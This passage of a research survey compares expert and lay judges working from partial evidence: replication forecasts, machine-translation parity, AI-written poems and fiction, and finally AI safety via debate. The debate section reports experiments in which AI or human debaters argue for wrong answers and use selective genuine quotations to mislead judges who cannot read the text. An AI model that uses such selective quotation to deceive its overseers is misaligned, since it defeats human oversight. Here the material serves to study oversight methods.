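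Two teams collected human forecasts of the replicability of 3,000 papers, one through surveys and markets and the other through the same kind of structured discussion that Marcoci used. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* reports that in an earlier trial, discussion groups classified 84% of 25 claims correctly. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) reports lower accuracy in the larger test. When the forecasts were checked against 37 replications, median accuracy was 73% for the markets and 68% for the discussion groups.

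The accuracy of the discussion groups ranged from 59% to 78%. The researchers could combine individual forecasts in many ways, including 38 formulas in *repliCATS-SCORE*, the dataset of the discussion groups' judgements. The Center for Open Science quotes success rates of 76% and 78% for the two methods, but these come from the best-performing measures. Someone choosing a measure in advance wouldn't know which would do best, so the medians are a better guide.

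SCORE's automated forecasts did worse. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, tested three AI systems they had designed to predict experts' assessments. The systems modestly matched the general distribution of human forecasts, but they couldn't distinguish claims that replicated from claims that didn't.

The Center for Open Science then ran a public competition for automated forecasts. Teams received details of each paper, a sentence or two stating the result, and often the effect size and p-value. The organisers graded the forecasts by Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with a success counted as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower scores are better, and giving every claim a 50% chance scores 0.25.

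None of the ten teams beat that score in the first round, according to Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025). All 15 teams beat it in the second, after the organisers had released the first round's outcomes for training. About 78% of the claims in the top fifth of the teams' forecasts replicated, compared with 33% of those in the bottom fifth. The third round used 41 claims from a different project, on health behaviour. The gap between the top and bottom fifths was still wide, at 61% to 29%, but only eight of 15 teams beat 0.25, according to Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*. The forecasts were too optimistic, perhaps because fewer claims replicated than in the earlier rounds. All these figures use each team's best set of forecasts, so they somewhat overstate how well the machines would do in practice.

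The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* states that automated forecasts would need to score consistently below 0.20 to be a viable way of evaluating research. Human forecasters may not meet that standard either. Chandrashekar and colleagues report average squared errors on the 28 classic studies of 0.22 for the market and 0.24 for the survey.

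## Machine translation rated one sentence at a time

Researchers who compare translation systems depend on people's ratings, because no test exists for the quality of a translation in the way that a replication can test a forecast about a research finding. For years they collected most of these ratings one sentence at a time. In 2018 this practice contributed to a claim that a machine translated news as well as professionals did. In the dispute that followed, some researchers varied how much of the text raters saw, and others varied who the raters were.

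### Microsoft's claim of parity

In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) tested a Microsoft system on news articles from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which compares translation systems every year. Bilingual crowd workers saw a Chinese sentence with one English translation and used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning. They saw the sentences in random order, without the surrounding articles.

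The best version of the system averaged 69.0 and a professional translation 68.5, with at least 1,827 ratings for each. Hassan and colleagues had defined human parity as no statistically significant difference between such scores, so they concluded that the system had reached it. They added that parity didn't mean the translations were free of errors, and that the result might not hold for other languages or kinds of text.

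These raters evidently found the two translations about equally accurate. The lack of a significant difference doesn't usually show that two things are equal, but here there were many ratings and the gap was only half a point. The result depended on which human translation the machine was compared with. The human translation that WMT originally published for the same sentences averaged only 62.1.

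The result also depended on the choice of articles. Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, pointed out that half of the Chinese sentences were translations from English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, which makes it easier for a machine to translate. When they re-analysed Microsoft's ratings, the human translation led by about five points out of 100 on sentences originally written in Chinese, a significant lead when those sentences were analysed separately. The lead disappeared on sentences originally written in English. So even crowd workers rating single sentences had noticed some difference, but the mixture of texts had hidden it.

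### Single sentences and whole articles

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, had professional translators compare the same human and machine translations, using only articles originally written in Chinese. The raters saw the two translations side by side and chose the better one or called a tie. Four judged accuracy with the Chinese text in view, and four others judged which was better English without seeing it. Each rater judged 50 whole articles, averaging about eight sentences, and 104 randomly chosen single sentences.

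| Question and unit | Machine better | Tie | Human better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Accuracy, whole articles | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Fluency, whole articles | 22% | 29% | 50% |

The translators had no significant preference on accuracy when they saw single sentences, but they significantly preferred the human translation when they saw whole articles. They preferred the human translation on fluency in both cases.

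The accuracy figures for single sentences come from only two of the four translators. Läubli and colleagues left out the other two because some of their sentences came from articles they had also judged whole. The two who were counted preferred the machine by 103 to 86 on sentences and the human by 49 to 36 on articles. Leaving out the other two therefore did not create the contrast between sentences and articles, even though they had preferred the human translation on sentences by 98 to 76. If all four are counted, the sentence judgements are almost level, at 184 for the human and 179 for the machine.

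Individual judgements were not very reliable. When two translators compared the accuracy of the same two versions of an article, they gave the same answer only 49% of the time, which is not much better than chance with three possible answers.

Läubli and colleagues then looked at articles in which the human translation had won clearly when judged as a whole but not sentence by sentence. In one, about a new app, the human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020), a joint follow-up by both groups of critics, gives two more examples. The machine turned the "Ullambana Cultural Festival" into the "Python Cultural Festival" one sentence later. It also wrote "his family"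 and then "their hard work" when referring to Zhang Binbin, a female Olympic shooter.

Errors like these probably don't explain the whole difference. For the follow-up, a bilingual researcher checked 150 sentences in context and found at least one error in 118 of the machine's translations and 81 of the professional's. Only 12 of the machine's sentences contained an error the researcher classed as contextual, while 85 contained a wrong word or wrong grammar. Raters of single sentences must have missed or forgiven many errors that were visible within the sentence. The rest of the article may have helped raters notice wrong words by showing which sense of an ambiguous word the writer intended.

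Rating whole articles doesn't automatically favour the human translator, however. The follow-up also used a second professional translation, which an editor had revised heavily to make it read well. Raters of accuracy preferred this translation to the machine's by 12 percentage points on single sentences and by 9 on whole articles. It lost part of the meaning in 62 of the 150 sentences, compared with 34 for the machine's, so accuracy was also a weakness.

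A larger comparison supports the original finding. In WMT's 2019 evaluation of English–Czech translation, the human translator's lead over one system was 11–22% when raters scored segments in isolation, 24% when they could also see the surrounding document, and 39% when they scored whole documents. In 2018, under WMT's earlier method, the same system outscored the human translation.

### How acceptable sentences can make a wrong passage

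Suppose that a Finnish newspaper reports on an engineer who found cracks in a bridge called Satamasilta and closed it. A machine produces this translation:

"The engineer Aino Laine inspected Harbour Bridge on Monday. She found cracks in two of the supports. That evening he closed Port Bridge to traffic."

Each sentence is good English and a defensible translation of the Finnish. Finnish has one pronoun for "he" and "she", and *satama* can mean "harbour" or "port". Someone who rated the third sentence alone would have no reason to mark it down. But someone who read the whole passage would conclude that a woman found cracks in one bridge and a man closed another, and might drive over the damaged one. Even careful raters could not detect this mistake by judging each sentence separately, because it lies in how the sentences fit together.

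Random sampling is particularly bad at catching such mistakes. An error that shows in one sentence of an article with n sentences has a chance of k/n of appearing in a random sample of k of them. If the error shows only when two particular sentences are compared, the sample must contain both, and the chance is

k(k − 1)/(n(n − 1))

A random sample of four sentences from an eight-sentence article has a 50% chance of including a given sentence and about a 21% chance of including both sentences of a given pair. Even when the sample includes two sentences that contradict each other, the rater has to see them together and realise that they belong to the same article. Surgeons gave an operation similar ratings whether they watched selected clips or the full film, but the clips covered every phase of the operation. Consecutive sentences are better than scattered ones when the contradictory sentences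 are close together, as they are here.

### Professional translators and untrained raters

To study the effect of training, Toral and colleagues compared two professional translators with three bilingual researchers who worked on language technology but had no translation qualifications. All five saw each Chinese sentence with its neighbours and ranked three translations of it, by a professional, Microsoft's system and Google Translate. For the articles originally written in Chinese, scores calculated from the professionals' rankings put the human translation 1.05 points above Microsoft's, a significant difference. The non-experts' rankings put it only 0.38 points above, which was not significant. The professionals also agreed with each other more, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.25 compared with 0.13 for the non-experts.

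Five people are too few for a firm conclusion, and the groups differed in native language as well as training. All three non-experts were native speakers of Chinese, while one of the two professionals was a native speaker of English. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk suspected that native speakers of the source language are more tolerant of translations that follow it word for word, as machine translations tend to do.

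Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, made a much larger comparison at Google. They had crowd workers and six professional translators rate translations from WMT's 2020 evaluation on the same scale from 0 to 6. Both groups could scroll through the whole document. Six other professionals marked every error they found, using Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). A minor error usually carried a penalty of 1 point, a major one 5, and a segment too garbled to analyse 25. The table shows the average results for some of the Chinese–English translations.

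| Translation | Crowd rating | Professional rating | Error points (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | 5.09 | 4.34 | 3.43 |
| Human B | 5.03 | 4.29 | 3.62 |
| VolcTrans | 5.04 | 4.03 | 5.03 |
| THUNLP | 5.11 | 3.98 | 5.34 |
| Online-B | 4.83 | 3.89 | 5.85 |

The crowd ranked a machine, THUNLP, first and Human B seventh of ten. Both groups of professionals ranked the two human translations highest, well ahead of every machine. The crowd's ratings were close together, as they were for surgery, so the exact order of its top few translations means little. But the professionals, using the same scale and with the same documents available, found a clear gap between human and machine translations.

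The crowd did better on English–German, where it also put two human translations first. It ranked a third human translation fifth, behind two machines, while the professionals ranked it third. The translators of that version had deliberately paraphrased an existing translation as heavily as possible. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check against the source. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) found in a German–English experiment that crowd workers also favoured literal machine output and marked down human translations that diverged from the reference. In terms of the lens model, closeness to the original wording is a cue that anyone can use, but it is a poor guide to whether a free translation is right.

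As in the surgery experiments, the ratings are compared with the opinions of other professionals, which favours the professional raters. The professional raters also gave three ratings per segment, while the crowd gave one. Still, the professionals who marked errors had to point to each mistake, which makes it harder to penalise a translation merely for being unusual. Mistranslated words and phrases made up the largest share of the major errors they found, and finding those requires a good knowledge of both languages.

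Either too little text or a lack of training can therefore be enough to hide a difference between human and machine translation. Läubli's professional raters showed no clear preference on accuracy when they saw one sentence at a time. Freitag's crowd workers saw whole documents but still failed to distinguish human from machine translations in Chinese–English. None of these experiments compared professionals and laypeople on both single sentences and whole documents, so it isn't known whether seeing the whole document helps professionals more than it helps laypeople.

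Partial samples are less of a problem for ranking systems than for judging one document. Freitag and colleagues simulated evaluations limited to 900 ratings per system and found that the ranking was most accurate when they took only three consecutive sentences from each document and covered more documents. However, the raters were professionals who could read the rest of the document.

### Human translators and newer systems

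The parity dispute concerned a system that translated each sentence separately and so could not ensure that names stayed consistent. Newer systems can translate a whole document at once, and WMT has changed its evaluation methods. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes an evaluation of 16 language pairs using documents originally written in the source language. For 14 of the pairs, annotators saw several segments of a document at once, most about a paragraph long. They marked each error as minor or major and then scored the segment from 0 to 100, a method called Error Span Annotation (ESA). For the other two pairs, professional translators used MQM.

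Under these stricter conditions, machines often did better than people. Of the 15 language pairs that had a human translation, only six had it in the top group. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro matched or beat the human translation in ten. On English–Russian, Gemini scored 83.4 and the human translation 70.5, but on English–Icelandic the human translation led 87.5 to 77.6. Kocmi and colleagues caution that WMT's professional translations don't go through the editing that a published book or a sworn translation would.

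The raters' training may still have mattered. For six of the 15 language pairs, the annotators were professional translators or linguists, and the human translation was in the top group for five of those pairs. For the other nine, the annotators were either university linguists, researchers and students or bilingual workers whom a crowdsourcing company had picked for their good record, and the human translation was in the top group only once. This pattern can't show that training made the difference, because the two sets of languages differ in other ways. For example, machines have much less text to learn from in Icelandic or Estonian than in Russian.

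The annotators' lack of training may not fully explain the English–Serbian results. A researcher with translation experience re-annotated 40 documents and found that the original annotators had overlooked words that don't exist in Serbian and marked correct passages as wrong. But the researcher still rated Gemini above the human translation on both errors and overall score. The human translation did have slightly more passages that were exceptionally natural and idiomatic, which an error count doesn't measure.

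WMT (2026) planned to have people evaluate every system submitted that year, whereas earlier rounds had used automatic scores to drop the weakest. According to Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, the task covered 23 translation directions and again used whole documents. The annotators use a contrastive version of ESA, judging several translations at once, and see weaker systems less often as the evaluation goes on.

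An automatic ranking of the 2026 entries shows why the choice of judge still matters. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), a language model rated the translations without a reference to compare them with. Machine translations that people had corrected came first, with an average rank of 1.3, while translations that people had written from scratch averaged 13.3. The corrected versions may have been more polished, or the model, like the crowd workers, may rate translations higher when they stay close to the source. The FACET paper notes that only human judgements can separate the two explanations.

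## Literary writing by people and AI, judged from excerpts

Poems and stories, unlike translations, can't be checked against an original, so researchers usually compare untrained readers' opinions with those of published writers or people who have studied creative writing.

### Poems and stories by students

For *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008) collected 205 very short science-fiction poems modelled on the haiku from American college students, who had ten minutes to write them. Ten published poets and 106 other students rated the poems' creativity from 1 to 6. The raters worked alone and without a rubric, as the Consensual Assessment Technique requires. The technique treats experts' combined opinion as the best available measure of creativity.

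The students' average ratings had a correlation of only 0.22 with the poets'. Everyone had read the poems in full, so limited evidence doesn't explain the low correlation. Random disagreement doesn't explain it either, because even perfectly reliable averages would have correlated at only about 0.24. A single student's ratings had a reliability of about 0.12, compared with 0.33 for a single poet, but averaging raised the reliability to 0.94 for the students and 0.83 for the poets. The students therefore shared a standard, but it had little to do with the poets'.

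The students also gave higher ratings, averaging 4.47 against the poets' 3.09, but that comparison is doubtful. The students' highest average for a poem was 6.88, which is impossible on a scale that stops at 6. If the students used a longer scale, their averages would be too high, but the correlation would not change.

Untrained readers agreed with experts much more closely on short stories than on poems. In *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique*, Kaufman, Baer and Cole (2009) used 203 stories, also written in ten minutes. The average ratings of 106 students correlated at 0.71 with those of ten professional writers. Yet the students agreed with each other slightly less about the stories than about the poems. The estimated reliability of ten students' combined ratings was 0.53 for stories and 0.58 for poems. Kaufman, Baer and Cole suggest that the students were closer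 to the experts on stories because most people read more fiction than poetry.

The correlation of 0.71 took more than a hundred students. In *Furious Activity vs. Understanding*, Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2013) drew 100 random groups of ten from the same students. The groups' correlations with the writers ranged from 0.22 to 0.76 and averaged 0.56. The researchers also had the stories rated by four groups of nine to twelve people with middling expertise, and these groups' correlations with the writers were much higher:

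| Raters | Correlation with professional writers |
|---|---|
| Students doing research on creativity | 0.91 |
| English teachers | 0.86 |
| Trainee primary-school teachers | 0.80 |
| Trainee English teachers | 0.77 |
| Ten untrained students, on average | 0.56 |

Knowledge of literature can't be the whole explanation, since the trainee primary-school teachers did about as well as the trainee English teachers. Some practice in assessing other people's work may be enough for stories this short, but it isn't enough for everything. When the same team asked for ratings of mousetrap designs, first-year engineering students' ratings of overall creativity correlated at 0.96 with psychology students' ratings but only 0.52 with professional engineers'. Both figures are imprecise because there were only five designs.

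### AI poems and famous poets

In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery reported that people with little interest in poetry rated poems by ChatGPT above poems by well-known poets. According to *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024), Porter and Machery chose five fairly short, not very famous poems by each of ten poets, from Chaucer and Shakespeare to Sylvia Plath. They then asked ChatGPT-3.5 for short poems in each poet's style and used the first five it produced.

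In one experiment, people saw five real poems by a poet alongside five AI imitations, and did slightly worse than chance at telling them apart. In the other, people rated ten poems, half of them by ChatGPT, on 14 qualities such as beauty, rhythm and originality, and tended to rate the AI poems higher. About 90% of participants said they read poetry a few times a year at most.

Porter and Machery think people preferred the AI poems partly because they were easier to understand. A difficult poem may reward close study, but a reader without the time or interest sees mainly the difficulty. The subject and mood of ChatGPT's poems were immediately clear. When people explained their guesses about who had written a poem, they complained more often that a human poem "doesn't make sense" than that an AI poem doesn't. On this account, untrained readers take ease of understanding for quality, much as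 crowd workers seem to take a translation's closeness to the source for quality.

Davis accepts this explanation but thinks the choice of poets exaggerated the effect. Most of them did not write for a mass audience, and he suspects that readers would have rated Robert Frost, Rudyard Kipling or Dorothy Parker more highly. Because the human poems were also the difficult ones, the experiment can't separate the effect of the author from that of difficulty. The ratings also covered only five human poems, so another selection might have given a different result, as in the music experiments. *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (2025) objects to the measure, arguing that the preferences of people who rarely read poetry reward superficial readability and leave out the depth that brings readers back to a poem.

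Davis also found that the AI poems were easy to recognise. Nearly all had a regular beat and rhymed in four-line stanzas. A simple rule based on rhyme and stanza form correctly classified about 88% of both the AI and the human poems. Davis devised the rule after seeing these poems, but it also correctly classified 85% of the 702 poems in an anthology of human verse. The readers didn't know to look for rhyme and stanza form, but Davis expects that five examples of each kind of poem would have taught them to.

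Readers have reacted similarly to prose. Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University used three short stories from literary journals and three by a later version of ChatGPT. According to The Indian Express' *AI-written stories fool readers just fine. It is knowing that ruins it*, people found the AI stories better and more absorbing. They also rated any story higher when told a person had written it. More than 1,600 people took part, according to Digital Trends' *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher*, but the experiment used only six stories.

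Literary experts have usually preferred human writing to AI writing. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists earlier experiments in which they preferred professional writers to AI, and others in which average readers preferred AI writing to human writing. But those experiments also differed in their models, human writers and tasks, so they can't show that the readers' training caused the difference in preferences.

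### Trained writers and general readers on the same excerpts

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared how novices and experts judged the same excerpts. The researchers recruited 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing and paid them $75 for each excerpt of up to 450 words. Each excerpt had to imitate one of 50 celebrated authors, such as Margaret Atwood or Kazuo Ishiguro. The writers received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style and a detailed account of what the excerpt should contain. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now several generations old, received the same instructions.

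The 28 writers were also the expert readers, though they never judged their own excerpts. The lay readers were 516 people from the US and UK with a college degree but no specialist training in writing or literature. Readers saw a human excerpt beside an AI one, without knowing which was which, and chose the one that was better written. In a separate task, they also saw the real author's version and chose the imitation that better captured its style. Three expert readers and 19 lay readers judged each of 150 pairs.

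The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o, or trained it further, on the work of 30 living authors, making a separate model for each. They cut each author's complete works into passages of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe the content of each passage, and trained the model to turn the description back into the passage. They excluded the passages that the writing tasks were based on from the training data. Each of the 30 models produced one excerpt, which readers compared with the three human imitations of the same author.

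The table shows how the results changed. An odds ratio above 1 means readers preferred the AI excerpts. The odds ratios for prompted models cover all three models, but the percentages are estimates for ChatGPT alone, taken from Revista Bula's *ChatGPT aprendeu a imitar Haruki Murakami, Salman Rushdie e Kazuo Ishiguro*.

| Readers and question | Odds ratio, prompted | Odds ratio, fine-tuned | Chose ChatGPT, prompted | Chose ChatGPT, fine-tuned |
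|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, quality | 0.13 | 1.87 | 19.3% | 57.8% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 5.42 | 62.1% | 69.9% |
| Trained writers, style | 0.16 | 8.16 | 32.0% | 74.1% |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | 16.65 | 52.5% | 80.3% |

The odds ratios make these preferences look stronger than they were. Each one divides the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one. If readers choose the AI excerpt in a share p of the pairs, those odds are p/(1 − p) and (1 − p)/p, so the odds ratio is

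(p/(1 − p))²

With p = 0.74, this comes to about 8.1. The trained writers' odds ratio of 8.16 for style therefore means they chose the fine-tuned excerpts about three times as often as the human ones, not eight times. Similarly, an odds ratio of 0.13 means they chose the human excerpts a little under three times as often as the prompted models' excerpts.

For quality, the gap between the two groups of readers shrank from 43 percentage points to 12. General readers had liked ChatGPT's writing from the start, and the share of pairs in which they chose the AI excerpt rose by only 8 points, while the trained writers' share rose by nearly 39. For style, the gap fell from about 20 points to 6. General readers still favoured the fine-tuned models by a significantly wider margin than trained writers did on both questions. The trained writers slightly preferred the AI excerpts on quality, choosing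 them in an estimated 52% to 63% of pairs (95% confidence interval, converted from the odds ratio).

Fine-tuning seems to have removed habits that annoyed the trained writers but hardly bothered general readers. A commercial detector identified 97% of the prompted excerpts as AI-written, but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The higher a prompted excerpt scored on the detector, the less often trained writers chose it, while general readers did not mark such excerpts down. According to Revista Bula, Dhillon said the trained writers disliked over-explained emotions and worn-out metaphors. But cliché density accounted for only 16% of the link between the detector's scores and the writers' choices, and all three measured features together accounted for 25%, so most of what put the writers off remains unidentified.

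The reasons readers gave also support Porter and Machery's account. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), a companion paper, reports that lay readers often praised an excerpt because it "flows well" or was better organised or easier to follow.

The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. These writers do not usually imitate famous authors, and one later said that she had worked under time constraints and treated the task as a paid job, although the researchers set no time limit. The fine-tuned models had trained on the imitated author's complete works, while the writers received 20 samples in their instructions. Chakrabarty and colleagues also report that readers preferred the AI's writing quality for 28 of the 30 authors, but general readers made 63 of the 72 judgements for each author, so that figure mostly reflects their opinion.

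### Better judgement or different taste

The experiment had no measure of quality apart from the readers' judgments, so it can't show directly which group judged correctly. But the trained writers were more consistent. They agreed with each other on the quality of the prompted excerpts at a kappa of 0.41, compared with 0.08 for general readers. On the fine-tuned excerpts, the trained writers' kappa was 0.67 and the general readers' was 0.12. The trained writers preferred the fine-tuned AI only slightly overall, so they must have largely agreed on which particular excerpts were better, whether a person or AI wrote them.

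This agreement could reflect skill or a taste that people pick up in MFA programmes. The link with the detector's scores shows that trained writers responded to a real difference between AI and human prose, but not that the difference made the prose worse. Prejudice against AI is an unlikely explanation, because the readers didn't know who had written what and the trained writers came to prefer the fine-tuned models' prose.

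Judgements of style come closer to having a right answer, because readers could see the author's own text. With the prompted excerpts, the trained writers clearly favoured the human imitations and agreed with each other fairly well (0.58). General readers split almost evenly and hardly agreed (0.10), which suggests that many of them couldn't tell which imitation was closer. Yet they chose the fine-tuned excerpts 80% of the time, much as the trained writers did. Apparently they could recognise a strong likeness, just as untrained listeners seem able to hear a large gap between two musicians but not a small one. The trained writers, then, were probably better judges of style.

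For Ishiguro, readers chose the AI excerpt 94% of the time on style but 49% on quality. Davis nevertheless thinks literary quality is close to objective. He argues that one could set out measurable criteria, such as richness and sophistication, by which a real Whitman poem easily beats ChatGPT's imitation. But a reader who wants something cheerful and clear could reasonably choose other criteria, and Davis grants that preferring the shallower poem may be perfectly reasonable.

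An interest in literature doesn't guarantee that people will admire what critics admire, either. Davis recalls a 1920s experiment in which the critic I. A. Richards gave his students 13 poems without the authors' names. According to George Orwell's account, the students showed little enthusiasm for a sonnet by John Donne, whose reputation was then at its height, and several praised a bombastic poem by Alfred Noyes.

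Kaufman and colleagues argue that the right judge depends on the purpose. A film studio that wants to predict ticket sales may do better to ask ordinary filmgoers than critics, and the same applies to a publisher of popular fiction. General readers' preference for ChatGPT's prose is good evidence of what such readers enjoy in a short excerpt, but weak evidence of whether the prose meets a professional standard, because they were almost indifferent to faults that professionals noticed.

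### What a few hundred words leave out

An excerpt of 450 words is less than half a per cent of a 100,000-word novel. Chakrabarty and colleagues chose this length because it isolates the voice and style that a writer has to sustain in any longer work, and because the models of the time could not keep a long narrative coherent. But readers can't tell from an excerpt whether a plot works, a character develops or an ending is earned. One of the trained writers noted afterwards that the test had used excerpts, not a novel. The fine-tuning also used separate passages, so the models never had to connect one to the next.

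A single excerpt also hides repetition. Davis noticed that all five of ChatGPT's imitations of T. S. Eliot contain the word "city" or "cityscape". This is unremarkable in one poem but would become tiresome over a whole collection. Readers in the fine-tuning experiment saw only one excerpt from each model, so they could not have noticed such repetition.

Researchers have since tested longer AI fiction. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,000 story prompts and found that they often contradict what they have already written. The most common mistakes were about facts and the order of events, and mistakes tended to appear around the middle of a story. Someone who read only the opening would miss many of them, and a passage from the middle might contain only one half of a contradiction, as with the translated articles. *ConWriter* (2026) reports that contradictions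 usually become more likely as stories get longer, though not for every model.

A judge who reads a whole story can still miss many of its errors. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) deals with AI stories of up to 100,000 words. When an AI judge reads a whole story of 50,000 words or more, the number of contradictions it reports grows far more slowly than the story's length, because it can't list them all. The researchers therefore had the judge look for errors in roughly the last 10,000 words, a passage short enough to read closely, and check each one against everything that came before.

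It is less demanding to check only the faults that someone else has found. In *From Personas to Plot* (2026), AI evaluators commented on stories of 20 and 100 pages, and people then read the relevant parts to check a sample of the comments. The comments were generally justified. But this method can catch only false alarms, since the human readers would not have been shown a plot hole that the AI evaluators had missed.

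Readers' tastes also differ when they read complete stories. In *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026), people gave scores out of 100 to 15 complete AI stories produced by three methods. The methods' average scores were 84.5, 80.5 and 80.1. Readers' scores for the same story differed by an average of 5.5 points on coherence, 7.5 on plot and 9 on style and creativity, often more than the 4.4 points between the best and worst methods. An automatic judge scored the stories 5.7 points higher than people did, and its scores correlated with theirs at 0.55 overall but only 0.38 on style and creativity.

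It is still unclear how much training in writing would help people judge a complete AI novel. Trained writers' advantage over untrained readers might grow, because they know how a plot should be built. But it could also shrink, since anyone who reads to the end can notice contradictions, such as a dead character reappearing.

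## Answers about a text the judge cannot read

In the experiments so far, researchers usually chose the fragment, and they had no stake in the verdict. Judging is harder when whoever picks the excerpts wants to win, because every quotation can be genuine while the selection misleads. Researchers have studied this with questions about a long story that the judge can't read. The judge must choose between a right and a wrong answer using only arguments and short quotations supplied by people or AI models that have read the story. The set-up represents a layperson reviewing the work of an AI system that knows more than they do, although the judge is a novice only in not having read the story.

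In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems argue for opposing answers while a person decides between them. They hoped it would be harder to lie than to refute a lie. In their first test, the judge was a computer program that had to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when competing AI systems chose the pixels. In *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019) had an AI system pick the sentences in a passage that best supported a given answer. With these sentences, people could answer questions correctly from about 20% of the passage, but the sentences also made whichever answer they supported seem more plausible.

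Most of the later experiments use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Researchers pair the right answer with a tempting wrong one, so a judge who guesses is right half the time. The right answer is a firmer standard than a jury's verdict on a pianist, because anyone who doubts it can check it against the story.

### Arguments that added nothing

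For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to defend the right or the wrong answer to each question. Writers had 500 characters for each argument and could add up to three quotations. They earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, five times as large for a wrong answer as for a right one.

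The judges were 194 crowd workers, who had 90 seconds with the story, enough to search it but not to read it. They answered some questions with the story alone, some with quotations as well, and some with both quotations and arguments. The quotations improved their accuracy, but the arguments did not improve it further. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that had tempted both hurried and careful readers. Workers scored 68.0% on these questions with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations, and 71.7% with both quotations and arguments.

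The number of quotations seems to have swayed the workers, although a writer can find several to support either answer. When workers saw the arguments, each extra quotation raised the share who chose the answer it supported by about four percentage points. In a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter of workers said they mistrusted and ignored the arguments.

The two writers had not replied to each other, so *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments. The researchers kept the better half of a pool of 32 judges and allowed them up to five minutes. These judges answered 74.8% of questions correctly with the story and quotations, 72.8% with the first arguments added, and 72.2% with the counter-arguments too, but the differences were not significant. In both experiments, judges could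 use the quotations to find the relevant parts of the story and read the sentences around them, so they may have had little need for the arguments.

### Debates about a hidden story

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the whole story from the judges. The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges, so these judges knew more about arguing than most laypeople. In each round, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation that the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop, losing a few points for every extra round. In other sessions, a single adviser was randomly assigned to defend the right or the wrong answer and had twice as much space.

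Judges were right in 84% of the debates and 74% of the sessions with a single adviser. Corrected for guessing, these scores are 0.68 and 0.48. On average, the debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story and the single advisers revealed 5.8%. A random sample that small would usually miss the decisive sentence, so the judges succeeded because the debaters knew which sentences mattered.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after hearing a single adviser. GPT-4 argued so badly for wrong answers that judges hardly needed to hear an opponent. Judges rejected the wrong answer 87% of the time when GPT-4 defended it alone, compared with 60% when a person did.

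Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from a slightly later model, GPT-4 Turbo. The model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the debate used the one it rated most persuasive. Software checked every quotation against the story, and the researchers told judges to trust only the quotations it had confirmed. A debate lasted three rounds and at most 900 words. The 21 judges, chosen from 30 because they agreed with one another and explained their answers well, made 953 judgements about 47 questions.

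These judges scored 88% with a debate and 78% with a single adviser. People who saw only the question and the two answers scored 60%. After correction for guessing, the three scores are 0.76, 0.56 and 0.20. The 60% comes from a separate set of 24 questions, so the improvement over no help is approximate. People who could read the stories had scored 89% on a broader set of hard questions, close to the judges' 88% with a debate, but such readers would probably have done better on these 47. Judges did no better when they could question the debaters.

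Without a check on quotations, a debater could make up a passage. The software checks only that the quoted words appear in the story. It can't establish whether the debater has interpreted them fairly or whether the next paragraph contradicts them. In a further test with an AI judge, accuracy was lowest when the debaters could argue but not quote, and highest when they could quote but not argue. That fits Parrish's first experiment, and also the forecasts of replications, where one added line about the evidence helped laypeople.

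Accuracy after debates also rose, from 88% to between 95% and 98%, when Khan and colleagues pooled the judges' answers and weighted each by the judge's confidence. Few questions can therefore have misled most of the judges, unlike the look-alike fingerprints, which fooled groups of novices as often as individuals.

### The missing quotation

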